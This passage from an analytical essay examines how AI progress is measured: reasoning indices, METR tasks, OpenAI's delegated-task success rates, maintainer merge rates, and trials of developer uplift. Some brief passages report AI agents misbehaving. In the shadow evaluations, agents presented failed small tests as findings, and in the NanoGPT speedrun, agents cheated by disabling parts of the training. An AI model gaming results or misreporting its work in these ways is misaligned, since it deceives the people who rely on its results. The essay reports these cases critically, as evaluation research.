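The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI) combines several of these methods. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a measure of reasoning on questions where evidence is limited and the answer cannot practically be verified, so one has to rely heavily on argument. Four of the six researchers work at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and two at Anthropic. They hope that AI systems will help reduce the risks from advanced AI, and much of that work involves such questions.

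The index is a weighted average of three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Items | What earns a high score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 1,461 arguments against 560 short position texts | Rating the arguments as experts did | 60% |
| ACCoRD | 567 tests of logical consistency | Giving answers that don't contradict each other | 20% |
| DTBench | 407 multiple-choice questions | Picking the correct answer | 20% |

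LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) covers topics such as philosophy, decision theory and AI risk. Nobody can look up whether a philosophical position is true, so the benchmark instead uses ratings of how good a particular argument against it is. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the arguments using a detailed rubric, and other researchers independently rated some of them. For about 50 arguments, four to six people gave separate ratings and then discussed them for seven to eight hours in total. The raters agreed with one another more than with the models.

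There are 2,140 ratings in all, so more than half of the arguments must have had only one rater. LMCA therefore largely measures how closely a model's opinions match those of one specialist. The agreement between raters suggests that her ratings are not idiosyncratic, but people who work on the same questions in the same community could still make the same mistakes.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) tests whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. For example, it might ask one copy of a model for the probability of A and another copy for the probability of A and B together. The second number can't be higher than the first, whatever A and B are. AI models generated close to 14,000 such constraints, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked and approved. A model that contradicts itself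 is unreliable on the topic, but passing the test doesn't show that a model is reliable, because a model with consistent but unreasonable beliefs would also pass.

DTBench (Decision Theory Benchmark) has questions about unusual decisions, such as how to act when someone has accurately predicted your choice or when you are dealing with a near copy of yourself. Caspar Oesterheld, who has published on decision theory, wrote most of the questions, and Cooper validated them all. A further 130 questions about a model's attitudes in decision theory don't count towards the index, so that preferences don't affect a measure of ability.

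In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the index, with a margin of error of 2.1. Random guessing would score 0. Based on how much raters disagree, Cooper and colleagues estimate that the best possible ratings would score about 85 on LMCA and about 100 on the other two benchmarks. LMCA makes up 60% of the index and the other two 20% each, so the highest achievable score on the index is about 91.

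Scores differ across the benchmarks in this average. On DTBench, which has an answer key, Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of the questions right. If Opus 5 does about as well there, it must average about 68 on LMCA and ACCoRD, where the corresponding ceiling is 89. Most of the remaining room for improvement is on these two benchmarks, which have no answer key.

The index also ranks models a little differently from ordinary benchmarks. Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash lead their companies' line-ups on many outside tests, but each scored below another model from the same company on the CRI. Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will begin to saturate around August 2027.

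They have also tried using LMCA to test whether models can come up with good arguments. One model writes a new argument against a position, and a second model rates it after seeing the rubric and, for example, three existing arguments with their human ratings. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, but this test doesn't yet count towards the index.

### METR's judgement tasks

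In June 2026, METR (2026) reported how agents did on eight open-ended challenges closer to its own work. These ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents did much worse on challenges that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues came with tasks that require judgement in AI research. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. The task is demanding because the designer has to foresee what people could learn from a result and how an agent might cheat, and a flaw may show up only after weeks of use. METR's staff are well placed to grade the designs, but usefulness to METR is a narrow standard, because a competent design would fail if it duplicated a test METR already has.

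Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, but that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Both can be true if the bar is lower than practical usefulness, so that a proposal could pass by being good enough to discuss at a meeting, even if it isn't good enough to build.

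In another task, models scored philosophical arguments, much as they do in LMCA, and did worse than humans. The human standard again comes from people whose ratings vary, so the size of any shortfall depends on how much those people agree.

The design task suggests a real improvement over the year, but verbal grades don't give a growth rate. Nobody can say whether the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is larger or smaller than a doubling of the time horizon. METR's Matt Putz expects that it will remain difficult to establish trends on hard-to-verify tasks.

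### Two research questions and two rejections

Kirgis and colleagues tested judgement over a whole research project, using a method they call a shadow evaluation. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's work as if they were reviewing it for a conference. The agent can't look up the findings, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

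The usual alternative is to send AI-written papers to a conference and see whether anonymous reviewers accept them. One of three papers by AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana, scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025. But AI-written papers are cheap to produce, and developers don't have to disclose rejections. If each paper has an independent 20% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits ten has an 89% chance of getting at least one accepted.

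For the shadow evaluations, the authors of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 supplied their research questions. One was about personas and the other about TabPFN, a model for data in tables. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs, with a harness called OpenClaw. Each had six days, $3,000 for calls to the model, further credits for graphics processors and full access to the web. The original authors gave the resulting papers these scores:

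| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

Both overall scores are clear rejections. The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial ideas closely resembled those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small data sets they had made up or picked by hand, and presented the failures as substantive findings. When a small test finds no effect, the reason is often that the test was too small to detect one. Knowing when the evidence is good enough to settle a question is a large part of research judgement.

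The agents also managed their projects badly. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. Both spent less than half of their budget for model calls, although they could see the balance and had instructions encouraging them to use the rest. They finished hours early, with papers that did not meet their own standards. They ignored the limit on paper length, so neither paper met the conference's formal requirements.

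During the project, the agents sent drafts to AI reviewers. In dozens of rounds, the reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the objections that the human reviewers made later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their existing results rather than designing better experiments. This is mildly encouraging for AI grading, because AI reviewers seem to recognise some weaknesses that agents can't repair. But a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about these two papers, so testing whether AI reviewers can recognise good research would require giving them good papers too.

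Two papers are a small sample, and the human reviewers were not neutral. They knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge both problems but consider the papers unambiguously poor, and they released the reviews and much of the agents' work so that others can judge. A weak harness doesn't seem to be the main explanation, because they saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then, so the result describes the agents of mid-2026 and doesn't establish a lasting limit.

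### Whether AI improves faster where results are verifiable

These results fit a common view that AI advances fastest on verifiable tasks. The main reason to expect this is how companies train their models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that earned high scores more likely. A program can grade a million attempts at coding problems at little cost. If an expert needed half an hour to grade a research plan, a million plans would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Companies can use AI graders instead, but then the model learns the graders' mistakes too.

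Verifiability can also help an agent during the task itself. An agent that can measure its progress can try many changes and keep the ones that work, which is called hill climbing. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, agents have to recreate complex programs in another programming language without seeing the source code. METR says they can complete some tasks that would take people weeks. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent can't use hill climbing to find a good set of hypotheses or to realise that it should start again.

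Some of the evidence for the view is weaker than it looks, because models can be better at verifiable tasks without improving faster at them. METR's challenges, the shadow evaluations and the gap between DTBench and LMCA all suggest that models are better at these tasks. The evidence that they are improving faster comes largely from tests that a program or an answer key can score. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, describes the advances of 2025 as strongest where answers are easy to verify. It cites a rise from about 5% to 25% on Humanity's Last Exam within the year, and from about 75% to 85% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Both tests have answer keys, so the scores show rapid progress on verifiable questions but don't compare it with progress on other work.

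Epoch AI qualifies its finding that progress accelerated in 2024. It notes that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have accelerated on tasks whose results are harder to verify. Measures of judgement have also improved. The CRI has been rising since late 2024, and METR's grades for evaluation design improved within a year. These results cannot show that judgement is improving more slowly, because there is no common scale for comparing a point on the CRI with a doubling of the time horizon.

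Analysts can avoid this problem by checking whether agents do unusually well on the easily verified tasks within a single suite. One analyst tried this with METR's software tasks. For each task, he compared the success rates of four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, with the rates that METR's curves predict from the time people need to complete it. If a curve predicts 60% and the model succeeds 90% of the time, the task is easier for AI than its length suggests. GPT-5.4 then explored each task and labelled it on about 25 yes-or-no factors, such as whether an agent can check its own score with little effort, whether it can improve its score in small steps and whether the task requires a new idea.

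The analyst had named three combinations of factors in advance as the most promising, but their effects were small and uncertain, and one went in the wrong direction. Only one of the other factors was statistically significant, and only barely, on one of three measures: whether an agent can solve the task by combining approaches it already knows.

He still believes agents are much stronger on some kinds of task than on others, and he blames the null result mostly on the data and his method. All the tasks come from a narrow range of automatically graded software work, and the difference may be much larger outside that range. The labels were crude, and he checked only some of them. METR's treatment of cheating and its imprecise figures for how long the tasks take humans may also have hidden a pattern. Many factors may also matter and overlap in ways a simple label can't capture.

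The first of these explanations is probably the most important. A program can grade every task in the suite, so companies could train models on any of them or on similar ones. The analysis could test whether agents benefit from checking their own work, but not whether companies benefit from having an automatic grader during training. It therefore provides little evidence about the main reason for expecting faster progress on verifiable tasks.

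The analyst guesses that agents do best on tasks that resemble their training data or allow hill climbing, and that this is because they have difficulty coming up with new approaches. Similarity to the training data is hard to separate from verifiability, because companies train most heavily on what they can verify. Results in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* suggest that verifiability doesn't fully explain which tasks agents do well. Agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involve writing code to run finished models, although code is usually easier to test.

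A better experiment would use tasks that are easy to verify but unlike anything in training. The closest example so far is WeirdML V2, the one measure on which Epoch AI found no acceleration. A program scores the models' solutions to its machine-learning problems. Models have to solve these problems without external tools, which recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. This suggests that progress depends on what companies train for, and that easy verification is not enough for faster progress. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before the first reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

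## How agents perform on real work

When a company's staff use agents all day, they produce a record of real tasks, including the vague requests and half-finished code that benchmark designers usually remove. These tasks have no answer key or human completion time, so the company has to work out afterwards whether the agent succeeded and estimate how long a person would have taken.

### OpenAI's records of delegated tasks

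In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for requests that its researchers made to coding agents during their normal work, and it updated the rates in November. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The records cover most, but not all, of their use of agents.

For the September report, an AI classifier judged whether the agent had succeeded at each task. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and did not plot points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

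Leaving out uncertain outcomes biases the sample towards verifiable tasks, even though every task in it comes from real work. If a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and the run finishes after the agent changes a setting, the classifier has clear evidence of the outcome. But when a researcher asks which of two experiments is more promising, there may be nothing to check for months.

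Estimates of human time also depend on judgement. For code changes that engineers made with AI, Epoch AI has prompted an AI model to estimate how many hours one experienced engineer would need to produce the same change alone and without AI tools. Giving the model extra tools and context left the median estimate unchanged. This suggests that the estimates are stable, though they could still be wrong.

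The November report uses an updated method and counts only successes without human intervention, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) explains. The difference is large. In the September data, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. The two reports therefore don't form a single series, but the November report gives comparable figures for March and October:

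| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

By October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had done on the shorter ones in March.

The rates also depend heavily on the kind of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI, from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, and from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

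| Kind of work | Success without intervention |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 54 percentage points, more than twice the improvement in either time band over seven months. Differences in task length may explain part of the gap, since a request to watch a training run could be a smaller job than a request for serving code. Even so, someone deciding whether to hand over a task would probably learn more from the kind of work it involves than from the average for tasks of that length.

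Anthropic reports that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, meaning that it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers 2 to 4 hours* (2026). Anthropic's figure is not directly comparable to OpenAI's because it is a share of all the work, while OpenAI's counts only the tasks people chose to delegate. If a company delegated a tenth of its work and agents succeeded at 90% of it, OpenAI's method would give 90%, while a measure of the share of all work would give 9%.

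### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses these records to argue that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading about real work. He starts with METR's 80% time horizon, which reached about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. For newer models, he relies on the rule of thumb that this horizon doubles with every five-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

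He then estimates how long a task can be before agents at the AI companies succeed less than 80% of the time. For OpenAI, he gets about 16 minutes, after raising the success rates to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for errors in the agents' tools. For Google, he gets about nine minutes, based on a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its model Gemini 4 Argon. The benchmark-based estimates are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast from the AI Futures Project, overshoots by a factor of more than 100.

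Naam's final premise is that horizons in real work are not doubling every few months, as they are on benchmarks. If they were, even a 100-fold gap would soon close, since it is only about seven doublings. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend or *AI 2027* would predict, so the gap is widening.

It may seem odd that agents can complete nearly half of all tasks of two to four hours and still have an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. A rough calculation shows how this can happen. We can put METR's logistic curve through OpenAI's two time bands, treating the tasks in them as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long (the geometric midpoints):

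| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steepness of the curve (β) | 1.0 | 0.66 | |
| 50% horizon | 51 min | 2 h 13 min | 2.6-fold |
| 80% horizon | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3-fold |

The 80% horizon for October matches Naam's partly by coincidence, because he adjusted the success rates and this calculation doesn't. The calculation also extends the curve far below the shortest task it uses. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have more than doubled, to 36 minutes. For the same reason, an agent's 80% horizon on METR's chart can fall when the agent gets better at long tasks.

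The calculation supports Naam's claim about growth in the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than the four months on METR's chart. The gap in level is also smaller at 50%. Claude Mythos had a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, seven times OpenAI's 2 hours 13 minutes.

### How much of the gap is real

The benchmark values in Naam's comparison are extrapolations from the index. If we replace them with the four hours that METR measured for Mythos, the ratios fall from 33 to 15 for OpenAI and from 41 to 27 for Google. This isn't a clean correction, because it compares models from different companies and different months. But it shows that about half of the gap at OpenAI depends on a rule of thumb that nobody has tested well at these lengths.

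Staff who know their own code also need less time than METR's baseliners, who are new to it. A job that takes a baseliner five hours might take a member of the team one hour, and would then count as a one-hour task in a company's records. Naam accepts that this could account for up to a factor of ten, but replies that his ratios are larger. A full factor of ten would still reduce the ratio of 33 to about three, and the ratio of 15 to 1.5. The correction applies only if the estimated times are for a member of the team rather than a newcomer.

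Impossible requests affect the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. If 10% of the tasks in OpenAI's October data were impossible for anyone, the success rates on the rest would be 51% and 39%, and the rough calculation above would give an 80% horizon of 26 minutes instead of 16. Naam has already made a similar adjustment and finds that it doesn't change his conclusions much. Vague requests are harder to classify, because working out what a colleague wants is part of most jobs. A good employee would ask for clarification, but if an agent asks and the researcher answers, a strict measure of unaided success might count the answer as an intervention.

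Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and this could distort the trend in either direction. Suppose an agent completes 60% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones. If a team gives it 80 routine tasks and 20 hard ones, its overall success rate is 50%. A better agent completes 75% of routine tasks and 25% of hard ones, so the team gives it more hard tasks, now 40 routine and 60 hard. The overall success rate falls to 45%, although the new agent is better at both kinds of task.

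OpenAI's September report found that staff were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, so its success rates may understate progress. But staff may also have learned which requests are likely to work, which would raise the rates even if the models hadn't improved. OpenAI cautions that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the rise since March. Naam's claim that the gap is growing depends on the mix of tasks having stayed reasonably stable, and there is good reason to think it didn't.

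Classifier errors are another problem for the 80% horizon. If the classifier labels 10% of successes as failures and 10% of failures as successes, an agent needs a true success rate of 87.5% to reach a measured rate of 80%. Errors in the estimated human times have a similar effect. Some four-hour tasks end up among the 15-minute ones, where they lower the success rate, and some short tasks end up among the long ones, where they raise it. Both kinds of error flatten the curve and tend to make the 80% horizon too short.

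Other errors would make the estimate too long. Agents may hand in work with mistakes that nobody notices until later, and the tasks that staff never delegate are probably ones they expect an agent to fail. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could make the estimate too long or too short. If a classifier finds 46 successes, 54 failures and 30 uncertain cases, the reported success rate is 46%, but the true rate could be from 35% to 58%.

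These problems make the figures of 33 and 41 unreliable. The real gap is probably smaller, though I doubt it would disappear. According to Newsroom America, METR's November update also found models weaker on tasks that require judgement than on coding. Much research work needs both. Naam has good reason to warn against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job an agent can take over inside a company. His evidence that the gap is widening is weaker, because it comes from one company over a few months and depends on the 80% threshold. Google's chart covers only one period, so it can't show a trend.

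Hanania nevertheless uses Naam's chart, in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, to answer a critic who had cited the exponential trends in METR's horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index as evidence that transformative AI is near. OpenAI's records give reason to doubt the levels on the METR and Epoch charts, but they don't show that progress in real work is slow, since the success rate on tasks of two to four hours doubled in seven months.

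### Whether maintainers would merge the code

An agent's code can do what someone asked for and still be unwelcome. It may duplicate an existing function, lack tests, or be so hard to follow that the next change takes much longer. The maintainers of open-source projects care about these problems when they decide whether to merge a contribution into the project, because they will have to look after the code for years.

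In August 2025, METR compared how often an agent's code passes tests with how often a maintainer could merge it. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and ran the tests that people had written for the same changes. The agent's code passed 38% of the time, but when METR reviewed the code by hand, it found none that a maintainer could have merged as it stood. The patches that passed needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work on average, mostly because of missing tests, poor formatting or low code quality.

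In March 2026 METR reported on a larger study with actual maintainers. Four of them, from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents and decided whether they would merge them. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the benchmark's tests. METR adjusted this figure for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, since they also rejected some human patches their projects had originally accepted.

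This problem differs from the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified, because a test can check a program's behaviour correctly and still miss everything else a maintainer cares about. It could also explain much of the gap between benchmarks and real work. If maintainers reject half of all passing patches, whatever the length of the task, an agent that passes the tests 80% of the time produces acceptable code only 40% of the time. Shorter tasks would not bring it to 80%, because even if it passed every test, maintainers would still reject half its patches.

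Human contributors normally revise their work after a review, but the agents in that study had no chance to respond to the maintainers' comments, so the rejections apply to first drafts. The study also tested agents from 2024 and 2025, and better instructions or further training might fix many of the defects, such as missing tests.

OpenAI's researchers have similar complaints about much newer agents. TechRadar reports that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. The Rundown AI reports that staff complained about "AI slop" in interviews. A classifier that checks only whether the code ran could count some of this work as successful.

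Reviewing quality by hand is slow. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, reports that the research team spent over a hundred hours analysing the agents' logs for the shadow evaluations of two research projects. Judging a finished piece of software can be much faster if the reviewer has just done the same job. An engineer could save a copy of the code before starting a task, complete the task, and later give an agent the old copy with the same instructions. With the problem still fresh in mind, the engineer would quickly see whether the agent's version was good enough to use instead.

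### Paid freelance projects

Freelance projects offer another standard of quality, because a client has already accepted and paid for a human version. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, consists of 240 such projects. They include product animations, architectural drawings, video games and data analysis. The median project took the freelancer about 11.5 hours.

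An agent receives the client's brief and the accompanying files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the freelancer's by this standard. At launch, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects.

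METR's results from that time would have suggested a much higher rate. GPT-5's horizons on METR's first suite imply about 21% success on software tasks that take a person 11.5 hours. But most of the freelance projects aren't software tasks, so the difference doesn't show that METR's measurements were wrong. Many of the projects involve video, sound or three-dimensional models, and a single corrupted file or badly drawn room can make the whole delivery worthless to a client.

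The launch result covers the agents of autumn 2025 and is a poor guide to what agents could do a year later. The rate also leaves out partial progress. If an agent did 90% of an animation well and a freelancer could finish it in an hour, the project would count as a failure, even though the client might save most of the cost.

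## How much AI speeds up people and laboratories

Uplift is the change in output or speed that AI causes. To measure it, researchers have to compare the work people do with AI to what the same people would have done without it, which nobody observes directly. An agent's success rate doesn't measure how much time the agent saves.

A strong agent may provide little uplift. If a researcher's experiments wait three days for computing time, an agent that writes the code in ten minutes instead of two hours hardly changes when the results arrive. When AI speeds up one part of a process, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

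1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

where f is the share of the original time that the part took and s is how many times faster it becomes. This is Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 60 of them five times faster. Those 60 hours shrink to 12 and the other 40 stay the same, so the project takes 52 hours and is about 1.9 times faster. Even an infinitely fast agent would leave the 40 hours untouched, so the limit is 2.5.

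A laboratory's progress depends on computing power as well as on its staff. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labour includes work by people and by AI, and compute means the computing power available for research. If AI made the staff four times as productive and compute stayed the same, software progress would be 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. A fourfold uplift for researchers is therefore consistent with a doubled pace for their laboratory.

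### METR's trials with software developers

A randomised trial doesn't depend on anyone's guess about how long the work would have taken without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, which found that AI tools slowed developers down, 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects, and chance decided for each task whether they could use AI. They had worked on these projects for five years on average. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The abstract, which Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints, compares the result with what people expected:

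| Source of the estimate | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

METR examined 20 possible explanations for the slowdown, such as the projects' quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools, and thought the experimental design was unlikely to be the main cause.

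The 19% slowdown is now a historical result, since it describes early-2025 tools used by developers who knew their code very well. But the developers' error about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the later evidence on uplift consists of people's estimates of their own gains.

METR started a new experiment with newer tools, but in February 2026 it announced that it would change the design. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably made the measured speedup too small. Suppose AI cuts working time by 50% for half the developers and by 10% for the rest. The average saving is 30%, but the trial would measure only 10% if everyone in the first group refused to take part.

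METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which it believes affected who took part. And it could not reliably measure how long each task took when developers ran several agents at once. If a developer supervises three agents for an hour and each finishes a task, recording three one-hour tasks would hide most of the gain.

METR concluded that the new data did not reliably show AI's current effect. Its later estimate of a speedup of about 20% is therefore probably much less reliable than its 2025 finding of a slowdown. The problem will be hard to avoid in future trials, because the developers who gain most from AI have the strongest reason to refuse to work without it.

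### What people say their agents are worth

Surveys are cheaper than trials, but the answers depend on what people understand by a gain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, asking how much more value they created with AI rather than how much faster they worked. The two can differ if people take on new tasks. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten, a tenfold speedup. But if she would never have spent ten hours on it, and the dashboard is worth two hours of her work, the gain in value is only twofold.

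In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt proposes a stricter definition for claims about whole companies. A fourfold uplift means that Anthropic would be indifferent between its present situation and having no AI but technical employees who all worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, without burning out. By Amdahl's law, even if AI did its part of the work instantly, it would have to help with at least three quarters of their working time to match this. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this.

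In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a staff survey. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, how its questions were framed, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Another approach would be to ask researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. Such a survey would measure stated value, so people would not have to estimate their speed without AI. It could in principle capture better ideas or less tedious work as well as saved time. Greenblatt's model could be used to convert an answer into an uplift. If a researcher would accept half as much compute to keep her agents, and the trade left her progress unchanged, the agents would have to multiply her labour by about 1.8.

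But nobody in such a survey has to pay the price they name. A researcher may also value her agents highly because she would fall behind colleagues who kept theirs. That disadvantage would disappear if everyone lost their agents at once, so adding up individual answers could overstate their value to the organisation.

### Counting code and experiments

Companies can measure activity without surveying their employees. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers contributed eight times as many lines of code a day as before, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

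In July, METR (2026) calculated what the eightfold increase would imply for a researcher's total output. In the Cobb–Douglas model, a standard one in economics, the uplift is M^β, where M is the factor by which code output increased and β is the share of time spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is 2.83. All of METR's models implied an uplift of more than two from coding agents alone, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

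The estimate of 2.83 exceeds the limit set by Amdahl's law, under which speeding up half of the work can never make the whole more than twice as fast. Amdahl's law assumes that each project needs a fixed amount of code, so at most twice as many projects would need at most twice as much code. An eightfold increase must then consist mostly of code that nobody would have written before, or of longer code for the same purpose. The Cobb–Douglas model instead treats additional code as useful even if other work doesn't increase. The estimate therefore depends on how valuable the extra tests, tools and dashboards are, which a count of lines can't measure.

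Counts of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) have similar problems, because developers can split the same work into more requests and reviewers may reject some.

Coding can also speed up much more than product releases. Suppose AI makes coding three times as fast at a company that then releases only 1.25 times as many products. Amdahl's law would give this result if coding made up 30% of the time needed for a release, and planning, review and testing could easily make up the other 70%. A manager who predicted releases from coding speed would expect far too many.

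At OpenAI, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work by mid-August 2026, or about 25 hours of agent time per person per day. Half of the researchers were using more than $600 worth of computing a day at the prices customers pay. Both figures measure input, so an agent that spends all night on a failed idea raises them. Experiments per active experimenter also reached a record, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had grown significantly, so the increase can't all be attributed to agents.

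OpenAI's data on internal requests for help is more informative about bottlenecks. Researchers posted fewer requests in a main internal support channel, and one team stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the requests. Agents seem to have shortened the delay in getting help, though OpenAI still expects research as a whole to speed up by less than the increase in its activity measures.

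According to Rodriguez on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Claude led 26% of research and development on Anthropic's R&D Automation Index in August 2026, up from almost zero earlier in the year. If people spent no time on that 26%, the work would take 74% as long, a speedup of 1.35 times. Time spent supervising Claude would lower this figure, and Claude's help with tasks that people still lead would raise it, so the index is a better measure of how work is divided than of how much faster it gets done.

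### The expenditure horizon

METR's expenditure horizon compares what people and AI agents must spend to achieve the same improvement, rather than measuring how long a task takes people. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which both are equally cost-effective. Agents are more cost-effective below that budget, and people are more cost-effective above it. The costs include human labour, the AI model and the computing power for experiments.

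Agents tend to find easy improvements cheaply and then stop making progress. Suppose people improve a program by 1% for every $1,000. An agent reaches 2% with the first $500 and 3% by $3,000, then makes no further gains. People also reach 3% at $3,000, so the expenditure horizon is $3,000. With $10,000, people would reach 10% and the agent would still be at 3%.

METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes through 82 documented improvements. Two of the most active contributors told METR how much work the improvements took, and Claude Opus 4.6 estimated it separately. Both estimates were about 16 hours of work per 1% speedup, most of it spent on ideas that did not work. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500.

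METR let six AI models work on the record version of March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Careful checks showed that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had made no real progress. GPT-5.5 achieved about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, compared with about $250,000 for all the human effort in the project.

METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain. The volunteers achieved a 33-fold speedup in total, equal to about 350 successive gains of 1%. At $2,500 each, these gains would have cost nearly $900,000, more than three times METR's estimate of the total cost. The early gains may have been much cheaper than the recent ones. If the recent ones cost more than $2,500 each, the estimates of the agents' horizons are too short, because people would need more money to match the agents.

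The speedrun's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but he considered most of them just changes to settings. The agents also cheated several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the end.

These results cover only models that worked alone, and stronger models have appeared since. A researcher who uses an agent can take over when it gets stuck, so a horizon of $3,300 doesn't rule out a large uplift. She could have agents make the cheap improvements on dozens of problems and spend her own time on the expensive ones. METR expects people and agents together to do better than either alone if people use the agents wisely, but its 2025 trial shows that they don't always. Testing this would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI.

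### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

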